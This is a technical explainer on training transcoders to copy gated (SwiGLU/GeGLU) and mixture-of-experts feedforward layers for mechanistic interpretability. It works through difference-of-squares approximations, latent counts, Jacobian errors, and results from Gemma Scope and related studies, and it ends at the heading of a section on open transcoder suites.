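# Fitting Transcoders to Gated (SwiGLU) and Mixture-of-Experts Feedforward Layers

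## What do gated and mixture-of-experts layers compute, and what does a transcoder copy?

A transcoder is an auxiliary neural network that reproduces what one feedforward layer of a language model computes, in a form that people can inspect. It has a single hidden layer with many more units than the layer it copies, but usually only a few dozen are active on any given token (a word or piece of a word). Transcoders are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's outputs by its internal computations. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored, and tested it on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Those models use an older, simpler kind of feedforward layer. The feedforward layers in today's open models multiply two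 projections of their input together, and many divide the computation among dozens or hundreds of small networks.

### The plain feedforward layer

A transformer language model keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feedforward layers, which most papers call MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), work on each token separately. In the older design the layer takes an input $x$ and returns

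$$y = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x),$$

leaving out constant terms. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ projects $x$ to a longer hidden vector, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry of that vector separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ projects the result back to the original length. The simplest nonlinearity is ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero.

Each hidden unit, or neuron, therefore has one row of $W_{\text{in}}$, the input direction it responds to, and one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, the direction it adds to the residual stream when active. Many neurons activate on several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, so people can't read the layer directly by matching each neuron to one concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, called superposition, which is that a model has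 to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

### Gated layers

A gated layer has two input projections where the older design has one:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right).$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, describe the gated layer as standard in recent open models between 1 and 27 billion parameters, including the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. For hidden unit $i$, the gate projection gives a number $g_i$ and the up projection gives a number $u_i$. The unit's activation is the product $a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$, which is what "neuron" means in a gated layer. The down projection turns the list of activations back into a vector of the original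 length.

SiLU is the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$. It is almost equal to $z$ for large positive $z$ and almost zero for large negative $z$, with a shallow dip below zero in between. A SiLU gate combined with an up projection is called SwiGLU. GeGLU replaces SiLU with GELU, a curve of very similar shape. Llama and Qwen use SwiGLU, and the Gemma models use GeGLU.

A gated neuron with $g = 3$ and $u = 2$ has an activation of about 5.7, because SiLU turns the 3 into about 2.86. With $g = 3$ and $u = -2$, the activation is about $-5.7$. With $g = -3$ and $u = 2$, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is only about $-0.28$. So a gated neuron, unlike a ReLU unit, can be strongly active in either sign, and a negative activation writes in the opposite direction from a positive one. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that strong positive and strong negative activations are about equally common, so they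 count each gated neuron as two units, one per sign, called sign-split neurons. When strongly active, each sign-split neuron responds to roughly one input direction, its effective encoder.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feedforward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. The idea dates from the early 1990s, when each expert was an entire neural network (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022, *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*). Work in 2013 stacked expert layers inside one network, but it mixed the outputs of all the experts and so had to run every expert on every input. A 2017 design used only the top few experts, and from 2020 onward engineers replaced transformers' feedforward layers with layers of this kind. MoE layers are attractive because a model can have more parameters without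 a matching increase in computation per token.

A component called the router makes the choice. It holds one vector per expert, takes the dot product of each with $x$, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, a set $S(x)$, and computes

$$y = \sum_{e \in S(x)} p_e(x)\, f_e(x) \;+\; c(x)\, f_{\text{shared}}(x).$$

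Here $f_e(x)$ is the output of expert $e$ and $p_e(x)$ is its router weight. The last term is present only in models with a shared expert, which runs on every token. The term's coefficient $c(x)$ is either a small learned gate or 1. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Ye et al., 2026) writes the layer in this form for current models. Each expert is itself a gated layer, with its own gate, up and down matrices. For a neuron inside an expert, the activated gate value, the up value and the router weight all depend on $x$, and their product scales the neuron's contribution to the output.

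Models differ in how they set the router weights. Suppose a router gives four experts the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the top two. A softmax over all four scores gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The formula Fedus and colleagues present keeps 0.64 and 0.24 as the weights of the chosen experts. The version Li and colleagues set out rescales those two weights to sum to one, giving about 0.73 and 0.27.

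MoE layers matter for interpretability because many strong open models use them. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an MoE model with 26 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. The report also reproduces part of the 19 June 2026 Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's blind comparisons of their answers. Eleven of the thirteen open-weight models in that excerpt are MoEs.

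The table gives the dimensions of two dense models (those without routed experts) and three MoEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the dimensions of the first four, and Li and colleagues give those of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Length of $x$ | Neurons per network | Routed experts | Experts per token | Neurons in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
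| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 10,240 | none | none | 10,240 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 14,336 | none | none | 14,336 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 2,816 | 704 per expert; 2,112 in the shared expert | 128 | 8, plus the shared expert | 92,224 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 2,048 | 512 per expert; 512 in the shared expert | 256 | 8, plus the shared expert | 131,584 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 2,880 per expert | 32 | 4 | 92,160 |

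On a single token, the MoE layer runs 7,744 neurons in Gemma 4, 4,608 in Qwen 3.5 and 11,520 in gpt-oss-20b. All three run fewer than the dense Llama layer, and only gpt-oss-20b runs more than the dense Gemma 3 layer. Over a whole body of text, though, each MoE layer uses roughly ten times as many neurons as a dense layer, and a dictionary that copies the MoE layer has to account for all of them.

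### The transcoder

The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues is a feedforward layer of the plain kind, made very wide:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

A transcoder's hidden units are called latents, or features, and the full set of them is the dictionary. Latent $i$ has an encoder direction, the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how active the latent is on a given input. It also has a decoder direction, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Skip transcoders, a variant, add a linear map directly from input to output. The basic formula doesn't multiply one projection of $x$ by another, so a transcoder of a gated layer has to approximate products with a sum of units that each depend on a single projection.

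Training runs the language model over a large body of text, records what goes into the layer and what comes out, and adjusts the transcoder to minimise

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The squared error is small when the transcoder's output closely matches the original layer's. The second term, an L1 penalty, grows with the latents' total activation and so pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. Without this penalty or a similar constraint, the transcoder would be another dense network, no easier to interpret than the original.

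Most recent transcoders enforce sparsity in one of two other ways. TopK keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses the number of active latents in advance and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Suppose four latents have the values 2.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5 before activation. ReLU leaves the first three active, TopK with $k = 1$ leaves only the first, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 leaves the first two. The number of active latents can vary from token to token under JumpReLU, which suits text where some tokens carry more information than others.

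JumpReLU is more awkward to train, because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing in the output and so gives the optimiser no signal. Shabalin and Piotrowski substitute an approximate gradient for inputs close to the threshold. They also use the sparsity penalty from the Anthropic interpretability team, which Ameisen and colleagues use too:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\|d_i\|\,z_i\right),$$

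where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The tanh flattens out, so a latent that is already clearly on pays little extra for being on more strongly. The length of $d_i$ appears because training could otherwise dodge the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection includes wide transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, with 262,144 latents per layer, or 25.6 times the layer's 10,240 neurons. One of them, at about two thirds of the model's depth, has an average of 47 active latents per token. A dictionary of this size would have only about twice as many latents as one Qwen 3.5 layer has neurons. Gemma 3 rescales the output of each feedforward layer in a further normalisation step before adding it to the residual stream, and the Gemma Scope transcoders copy the vector after that step. Anyone who compares their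 decoder directions with the columns of $W_{\text{down}}$ has to undo the rescaling first.

Transcoders grew out of sparse autoencoders, which have the same architecture and are also trained to keep few latents active. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it decomposes the activation vector at one point in the model. A transcoder instead predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it approximates the computation between those two points.

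### What the copy is for

Suppose transcoders have taken the place of two feedforward layers, one early and one late. The early transcoder adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream for each active latent $i$. The late transcoder takes the dot product of the residual stream with the encoder direction $e_j$ of each of its own latents. Because the residual stream is a plain sum of everything written to it, latent $i$ contributes

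$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to latent $j$ along the direct path. The activation $z_i$ changes from token to token. The factor $d_i \cdot e_j$ depends only on trained weights, and anyone can compute it once, without running the model on any text.

Two gated neurons have no such fixed link. The earlier neuron's output shifts the later neuron's gate value and up value, each by a fixed multiple, but the later layer multiplies the two values together, so the size of the effect depends on whatever else is in the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem when a feedforward layer lies between two of their latents. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on one input, which might show that a latent for Polish surnames before the layer activates some latent after it. The experiment would not show whether English surnames also activate the later latent on other inputs,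 or whether the later latent is sometimes inactive when the Polish surname latent is active.

Researchers can partly work out what a transcoder latent detects from the weights alone, without example text. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues computed the dot product of its encoder direction with the vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. The top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent appears to detect Eastern European surnames, mostly Polish.

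Fixed weights have a drawback that Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Every latent that writes to the residual stream has some dot product with every latent that later reads from it, and this product can be large even if the two latents are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the links of a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest were to latents with no clear relation to games. Weighting each link by how often the two latents are active together gave more sensible connections, but the results then depend heavily on these co-activation statistics.

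Replacement models and attribution graphs both build on the fixed links. A replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of its feedforward layers. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how much each active latent and each input token contributed to later latents and to the predicted next token. To keep the contributions additive, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the scale factors of the normalisation layers at their values for that prompt. The graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why attention moved it. They use cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read at one layer and can write to the output of that feedforward layer and of every later one.

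### How researchers measure a copy

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. L0 does not measure accuracy, so papers report it with a measure of error.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures the copied vector. With $y$ for the layer's true output, $\hat{y}$ for the transcoder's output and $\bar{y}$ for the average true output,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2}.$$

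An FVU of 0 means the transcoder copies the layer's output exactly, and an FVU of 1 means it does no better than always predicting the average output. If it does worse than that, the FVU is above 1. Some papers report explained variance, which is one minus FVU.

The KL divergence measures how much the replacement model's next-token probabilities differ from the original model's on the same text. If the original gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the replacement gives it $q(t)$, the divergence is $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, averaged over positions in the text. It is zero when the two predictions agree exactly. Dunefsky and colleagues use a related measure, the increase in the model's prediction error after the swap.

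Lower FVU does not always mean lower KL. An error in a direction that no later layer uses raises FVU without changing the predictions, and a small error in an important direction can change the predictions while adding little to FVU. Errors also build up when transcoders replace many layers, since each transcoder then receives inputs that earlier ones have already distorted. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the team had kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

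The replacement score is calculated from an attribution graph, which includes error nodes for the part of each layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. Error nodes have no inputs. Ameisen and colleagues take the size of every link, scale the links into each node so that they sum to one, and follow all the paths backward from the predicted token. Each path ends at a prompt token or an error node, and the replacement score is the share that ends at prompt tokens. On one example prompt, a graph from the 10-million-latent cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61, compared with 0.37 for a graph from ordinary per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents.

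The replacement score measures reconstruction, not whether the replacement model behaves like the original. The error nodes add back everything the transcoders missed, so the predictions behind the graph match the original's exactly, however poorly the transcoders copy the layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore group the score with FVU, and judge behaviour by KL and by how often the two models choose the same next token.

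## Why is a product hard for a ReLU transcoder to copy?

A transcoder can copy a neuron of a plain ReLU layer exactly with a single latent, using the neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$ as the encoder and its column of $W_{\text{out}}$ as the decoder. A gated neuron multiplies two projections, so no single latent can copy it exactly. The transcoder has to either build the product from several latents or use a copy that is right on only some inputs.

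### A difference of two squares

Take one SwiGLU neuron with gate value $g$ and up value $u$, so that its activation is $a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$. For positive $g$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ falls short of $g$ by the fraction $1/(1+e^{g})$. The shortfall is 27% at $g = 1$, 12% at $g = 2$, 5% at $g = 3$ and under 1% at $g = 5$. GELU gets there sooner and is only about 2% short at $g = 2$. Once the gate is clearly open, then, the neuron's activation is close to the plain product $gu$, and ordinary algebra gives

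$$gu = \frac{(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2}{4}.$$

The neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices are $w_g$ and $w_u$. The sum $g+u$ is the dot product of $x$ with $w_g + w_u$, and the difference $g-u$ is its dot product with $w_g - w_u$. Each square therefore depends on $x$ along only one direction, and a set of latents can build a function of that kind. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) uses the same difference of squares to approximate multiplication with ReLUs.

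Large gate values matter to trained models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that trained SwiGLU models get worse when an intervention suppresses the gate's response to large positive inputs. The neuron is also close to a scaled product near $g = 0$, where $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ is about $g/2$ and the neuron computes roughly half of $gu$. According to *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025), a gated layer with no activation function performs about as well as SwiGLU, and every output of such a layer is exactly quadratic in $x$. The paper also derives the best quadratic approximation of a gated unit for normally distributed inputs, but its experiments use a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, so they don't measure how nearly quadratic a language model's gated layer is.

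The identity fails when the gate is shut. At $(g,u) = (-3, 3)$, the product $gu$ is $-9$, but the neuron's activation is only about $-0.43$.

### Three inputs with the same sum

The inputs $(g,u) = (2,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(4,0)$ all have $g+u = 4$, so a latent that depends only on $g+u$ has the same activation on all three. The neuron's activations are about 3.52, 2.86 and 0. If the three inputs are equally common, the latent's best output is the average, 2.13, which is too low on the first two inputs and far too high on the last.

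The difference $g-u$ is 0, 2 and 4 on these inputs, so a second latent that reads it can supply the correction:

$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g+u-2.24) \;-\; 1.43\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g-u-1.53).$$

The first term gives 3.52 on all three inputs. The second is inactive at $(2,2)$ and subtracts about 0.67 at $(3,1)$ and about 3.52 at $(4,0)$, so the pair matches the neuron on all three, apart from rounding. The second latent writes in the opposite direction to the first. Anyone who looked at the second latent alone would see that it subtracts something whenever the gate value exceeds the up value by enough, but might not guess that it corrects another latent.

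Two latents don't copy the neuron accurately. At $(1,3)$ the neuron's activation is about 2.19, but the pair still gives 3.52 because $g-u$ is negative and the second latent is inactive. A third latent that reads $u-g$ could correct this error. At $(4,4)$ the activation is about 15.7 but the pair gives 11.5, so the copy also needs more latents that read $g+u$ and switch on at higher thresholds.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, describe a difference of two squares as a detector for one direction "and not" another. A strong positive activation requires a large $g+u$ without an equally large $g-u$. An ordinary latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Every input with positive $g$ and $u$ and $gu > c$ lies beyond the boundary $g+u = 2\sqrt{c}$, but inputs such as $(g,u) = (5,0)$, where the neuron is off, can lie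 there too. Adding two linear functions gives only another linear function, as Dooms and colleagues point out, so correcting for these inputs requires latents that switch on at different places.

### The price of a square

How many latents does a good copy take? Start with $t^2$ for $t$ between 0 and $T$. Cut the range into $m$ equal pieces of length $h = T/m$, mark the points on the curve where the pieces meet, and join them with straight lines. On the piece from $b$ to $b+h$, the line lies above the curve by $(t-b)(b+h-t)$. The gap is widest at the midpoint, where it is

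$$\frac{h^2}{4} = \frac{T^2}{4m^2}.$$

A set of $m$ ReLUs produces these joined lines exactly:

$$t^2 \approx h\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) + 2h\sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \mathrm{ReLU}(t - jh).$$

Each ReLU after the first adds $2h$ to the line's slope at one joint. Every ReLU stays active as $t$ grows, so all of them are active when $t$ is close to $T$. With $T = 8$ and $m = 8$, the copy of $4^2$ is $4 + 2(3+2+1) = 16$ and uses four active latents, while the copy of $8^2$ uses all eight.

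A gated neuron needs two squares, and these take extra latents because both $g+u$ and $g-u$ can be negative. Suppose $g$ runs from 0 to 4 and $u$ from $-4$ to 4, so the product reaches 16 and its slope in either variable reaches 4. The values in the table follow from the formulas above. Both sets of joined lines lie above their curves, so their errors partly cancel when the squares are subtracted, and the product is off by at most $h^2/16$.

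| Pieces in each square from 0 to 8 | Latents for one neuron | Most active at once | Largest error in the product | Largest error in a slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 | 24 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.5 |

The loss of sparsity is clearest at $(4,0)$, where the neuron's output is zero. With eight pieces, the transcoder still uses eight active latents, four for $g+u$ and four for $g-u$, and the two groups cancel.

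Gemma Scope 2's wide transcoders have 25.6 latents for each neuron of Gemma 3 4B, just enough to give every neuron the 24 latents in the last row. But the transcoder that averages 47 active latents per token could use eight or nine per neuron for only five or six neurons at a time. The 24 latents would also copy the product and not the SiLU neuron itself, which differs from the product by up to 1.1 in this range. Past a certain point, finer pieces improve the fit to the product but not to the neuron, and latents that read other directions have to make up the difference and also handle inputs where the gate is shut.

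Training may find a more efficient approximation than one with equal pieces along these two directions, but the number of latents needed still grows at the same basic rate as the permitted error shrinks. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1/2}$ units to approximate any smooth nonlinear function to within $\varepsilon$. Each time the permitted error falls to a quarter, this minimum doubles. Along any straight line through the input space, each ReLU switches at most once, so a network with few units must have a long stretch where its output is linear. The gap between a curved function and a linear one grows with the square of the length of that stretch. The argument also applies to JumpReLU, where each latent still switches at most once along a line. Under TopK,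 a latent can also switch off because others have overtaken it, so the output can have more pieces.

Depth would make the problem much easier. Yarotsky also shows that a deep ReLU network can square or multiply with a number of units proportional to only $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. His construction repeatedly feeds a tooth-shaped function into itself, and each repetition doubles the number of straight pieces. However, a transcoder has only one hidden layer because a latent in a second one would not read a single direction of the residual stream, so the fixed links between latents would be lost.

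### One latent for each sign

A transcoder might not need to copy the product over the whole range. If a neuron matters mostly when it is strongly active, one latent that fits those moments could be good enough. The direction that latent should read comes from the gradient, which is the input direction in which the activation rises fastest:

$$\nabla_x a = \mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\,u\,w_g + \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,w_u \;\approx\; u\,w_g + g\,w_u .$$

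The approximation on the right holds for large $g$, where the slope of SiLU is close to 1. The gradient points along $w_u + w_g$ when $u$ is about equal to $g$, and along $w_u - w_g$ when $u$ is about equal to $-g$. These two directions are the effective encoders of the two sign-split neurons.

A negative activation grows in magnitude as $a$ falls, so a ReLU latent that switches on for negative activations should have encoder direction $w_g - w_u$ and decoder direction $-w_{\text{down}}$, where $w_{\text{down}}$ is the neuron's column of the down projection. Flipping the signs of both directions leaves their outer product unchanged, so the pair $w_u - w_g$ and $w_{\text{down}}$ describes the same local effect.

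The latent also needs a threshold. Along the line $g = u$, the product is $s^2/4$, where $s = g+u$. The tangent to this curve at $s = 4$ is $2s - 4$, which reaches zero at $s = 2$. A latent with its threshold at $s = 2$ can therefore match both the value and the slope of the product at $s = 4$. A latent with a threshold of zero can match only one of them, because its slope equals its value divided by $s$, while the slope of $s^2/4$ is twice its value divided by $s$.

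All of this depends on $g$ and $u$ being of similar size, which strong activation doesn't guarantee. The products at $(g, u) = (2.83, 2.83)$ and $(8, 1)$ are both about 8. If the two rows are orthogonal and equally long, the gradient at the first point lines up exactly with $w_u + w_g$. At the second point, the gradient is mostly along $w_u$, and its cosine similarity with $w_u + w_g$ is only 0.79. In the limiting case where $u$ is zero, such as $(4, 0)$, the cosine is 0.71.

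There is still some reason to expect balanced values. If $g$ and $u$ behave like independent normal variables with mean zero and equal spread, a large product $c$ is most likely to come from $g = u = \sqrt{c}$ or $g = u = -\sqrt{c}$, because these are the points on the curve $gu = c$ closest to the origin. Only the first has an open gate. Real activations may not be normal, so this argument only makes balanced values plausible.

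Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the geometry in Gemma 3 4B, whose gates use GELU. They sampled 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 and averaged each neuron's gradient direction over its strong activations. The averages clustered around up plus gate and up minus gate, roughly as the derivation predicts. In one layer 22 neuron they examined closely, the activations peak sharply at zero, with long tails on both sides. The strong activations occur when the gate is open and form two groups, one with positive up values and one with negative. Because an average can hide a lot of variation between tokens, the result supports using the effective encoder to summarize a neuron's strong activations, but not to describe each one exactly.

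In the models Shabalin and Piotrowski surveyed, the gate and up rows of a neuron are nearly orthogonal. They take this to be why the two effective encoders are nearly orthogonal too, but the algebra gives a different condition:

$$(w_u + w_g)\cdot(w_u - w_g) = \|w_u\|^2 - \|w_g\|^2 .$$

The effective encoders are orthogonal when the two rows have equal length, whatever the angle between them. If the rows are orthogonal, the two effective encoders have the same length but need not be orthogonal.

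*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) also reports many neurons with roughly orthogonal gate and up rows, based on the weights of 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. But in some of these neurons the two rows still seem to stand for the same concept, so the neuron in effect checks for it twice. In such a neuron, $g$ and $u$ would tend to rise together, which is the case the effective encoder handles best. The paper also reports neurons for which weakly negative gate values matter. Those values reverse the sign of the neuron's output, and an encoder derived from strong activations does not account for them.

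Near-orthogonality may also fade during training. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tracked the absolute cosine similarity between the two rows in a Qwen3 model and in a model with a different attention design, and found that it rose steadily during pretraining. The paper connects the rise to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, over long training runs. If the rows became parallel and equal in length, $g$ and $u$ would be equal up to sign, and the product would reduce to a single square. The latents would then need only one direction, but they would still have to fit a curve.

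### Right output, wrong slope

People use transcoders to ask what would happen if an earlier part of the model had written something slightly different. The answer depends on the layer's slopes as well as its output. For a whole layer, the slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian, which gives the change in output for any small change in input:

$$J_{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\operatorname{diag}\!\left(\mathrm{SiLU}'(g)\odot u\right)W_{\text{gate}} + \operatorname{diag}\!\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\right)W_{\text{up}}\right].$$

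Here $g$ and $u$ are the vectors of all the neurons' gate and up values, and $\operatorname{diag}$ puts a vector on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix. Both vectors depend on $x$, so the Jacobian changes continuously as the input changes. The transcoder's Jacobian is simpler. With $A(x)$ for the set of active latents, $d_i$ for a decoder direction and $e_i$ for an encoder direction, it is

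$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{i \in A(x)} d_i\, e_i^{\top}.$$

This formula doesn't include the latents' activation strengths, so the transcoder's Jacobian changes only when the set of active latents changes.

For example, the two-latent copy from earlier matches the neuron's activation at all three points but has only two sets of slopes for them.

| $(g,u)$ | Activation, neuron and copy | Neuron's slopes in $g$ and $u$ | Copy's slopes in $g$ and $u$ |
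|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.52 | 2.18 and 1.76 | 2 and 2 |
| (3, 1) | 2.86 | 1.09 and 2.86 | 0.57 and 3.43 |
| (4, 0) | 0 | 0 and 3.93 | 0.57 and 3.43 |

Adding latents brings the slopes closer to the true ones, but slowly. On a piece of length $h$, the straight line's slope differs from the slope of $t^2$ by up to $h$, while its value differs by at most $h^2/4$. Doubling the number of pieces therefore cuts the largest value error to a quarter but the largest slope error only to a half. *Knowledge Transfer for Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) proves bounds with the same two rates for a ReLU network that multiplies two numbers. The gap is wider for squared errors, which the training loss and FVU measure. If the inputs are spread evenly over the range, each doubling divides the mean squared error in the value by 16 but the mean squared error in the slope only by 4, so a transcoder with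 a good FVU can still have poor slopes.

Sparsity adds a separate problem. At $(4,0)$ the neuron contributes nothing to the layer's output, yet its slope with respect to $u$ is 3.93, larger than any slope at the other two points. Any neuron with an open gate and an up value near zero likewise has a large slope but little or no output. The training loss compares only outputs, so on such a token it doesn't penalize the transcoder for having no latent active for that neuron. If no latent is active, the transcoder's Jacobian omits the neuron's part. A transcoder with 47 active latents has a Jacobian of rank 47 at most, while the gated layer in Gemma 3 4B adds up contributions from 10,240 neurons.

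Jacobian alignment measures how well the two matrices agree at a given token. It treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\sum_{jk} (J_{\text{MLP}})_{jk}\,(J_{\text{TC}})_{jk}}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\;\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F},$$

where $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the matrices are proportional, and 0 means they have nothing in common on this measure. Because a cosine ignores scale, a transcoder whose slopes were all half the right size would still score 1. The measure also forgives moderate errors within one neuron. If the neuron's rows are orthogonal and equally long, the two-latent copy scores at least 0.98 at all three points in the table.

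A sparse transcoder usually can't reach 1 for a whole layer, since its Jacobian has limited rank. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore compute a ceiling, which is the score of the best possible matrix whose rank equals the number of active latents. If $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ are the singular values of $J_{\text{MLP}}$ (the strengths of its independent input-output directions, in decreasing order), the ceiling for $k$ active latents is

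$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}\,.$$

With enough latents, a ReLU transcoder can approximate a gated layer arbitrarily closely over a bounded range of inputs. Using one latent for each sign of each neuron in Gemma 3 4B would take only 20,480 latents, with very few active per neuron, but the approximation would have the wrong slopes wherever $g$ and $u$ differ in size. Using more linear pieces improves the slopes but requires more latents in total and more active at once. Latents that multiply two projections would avoid this tradeoff, but would lose the fixed links that make transcoders useful for tracing circuits.

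## How well do ordinary transcoders fit gated layers?

In the first tests, on GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. These models don't have gated layers, and each neuron applies a GELU to a single projection. Transcoders did worse on Gemma 2 2B, which has gated layers. Gating is the obvious explanation, but the tests also differed in several other ways.

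### The comparison on ungated models

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers' outputs, varying the L1 penalty to get a range of sparsity levels. They replaced the layer's output with that of each transcoder or autoencoder and measured the increase in next-token loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. On all three models, the transcoders raised the loss as much as or less than the autoencoders did at the same L0. The transcoders' advantage seemed to grow with model size, which ranged from 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

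The autoencoders may have been at a disadvantage. The team tested learning rates only on transcoders, because compute was limited, and then used the chosen rate for both.

The paper also includes a blind test in which raters judged the interpretability of 50 latents from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an autoencoder on that layer's inputs. They rated 41 transcoder latents and 38 autoencoder latents interpretable, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the interpretable latents, a clearer difference was that 16 of the autoencoder's appeared to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the transcoder's.

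### The reversal on Gemma 2 2B

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models and one suite of transcoders, for the layers of Gemma 2 2B. At a fixed L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than autoencoders on the feedforward outputs did, the reverse of the result on GPT-2 small. The paper's appendix offers four possible explanations:

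- Transcoders may not scale as well as autoencoders to larger models or to modern architectures. The appendix gives gated layers as an example of the latter.
- JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, may help autoencoders more than transcoders. Dunefsky and colleagues used plain ReLU with an L1 penalty.
- There may be a mistake in Gemma Scope's transcoder code or in the earlier paper's autoencoder code.
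- Other training details may help autoencoders more. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and none of the usual methods for preventing dead latents, which never activate.

The last explanation is plausible because the tuning in each study favoured the method that performed better. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders with the autoencoder settings, except that they did not initialise the encoder as a copy of the decoder or subtract the output bias from the input. Those two steps make sense only when a dictionary's input and output are the same vector.

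The two studies also differed in transcoder width. Gemma Scope's transcoders have 16,384 latents for a layer of 9,216 neurons, or about 1.8 per neuron, which is too few to give every neuron one latent for each sign of its activation. The GPT-2 small transcoders in Dunefsky and colleagues' case studies include a latent numbered 21,046, so they have at least 6.8 latents for each of the layer's 3,072 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders with an expansion factor below four. A narrow dictionary also limits an autoencoder, but an autoencoder only has to reconstruct a vector of 2,304 numbers, while a transcoder has to approximate the whole computation that produced it.

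### The open suites

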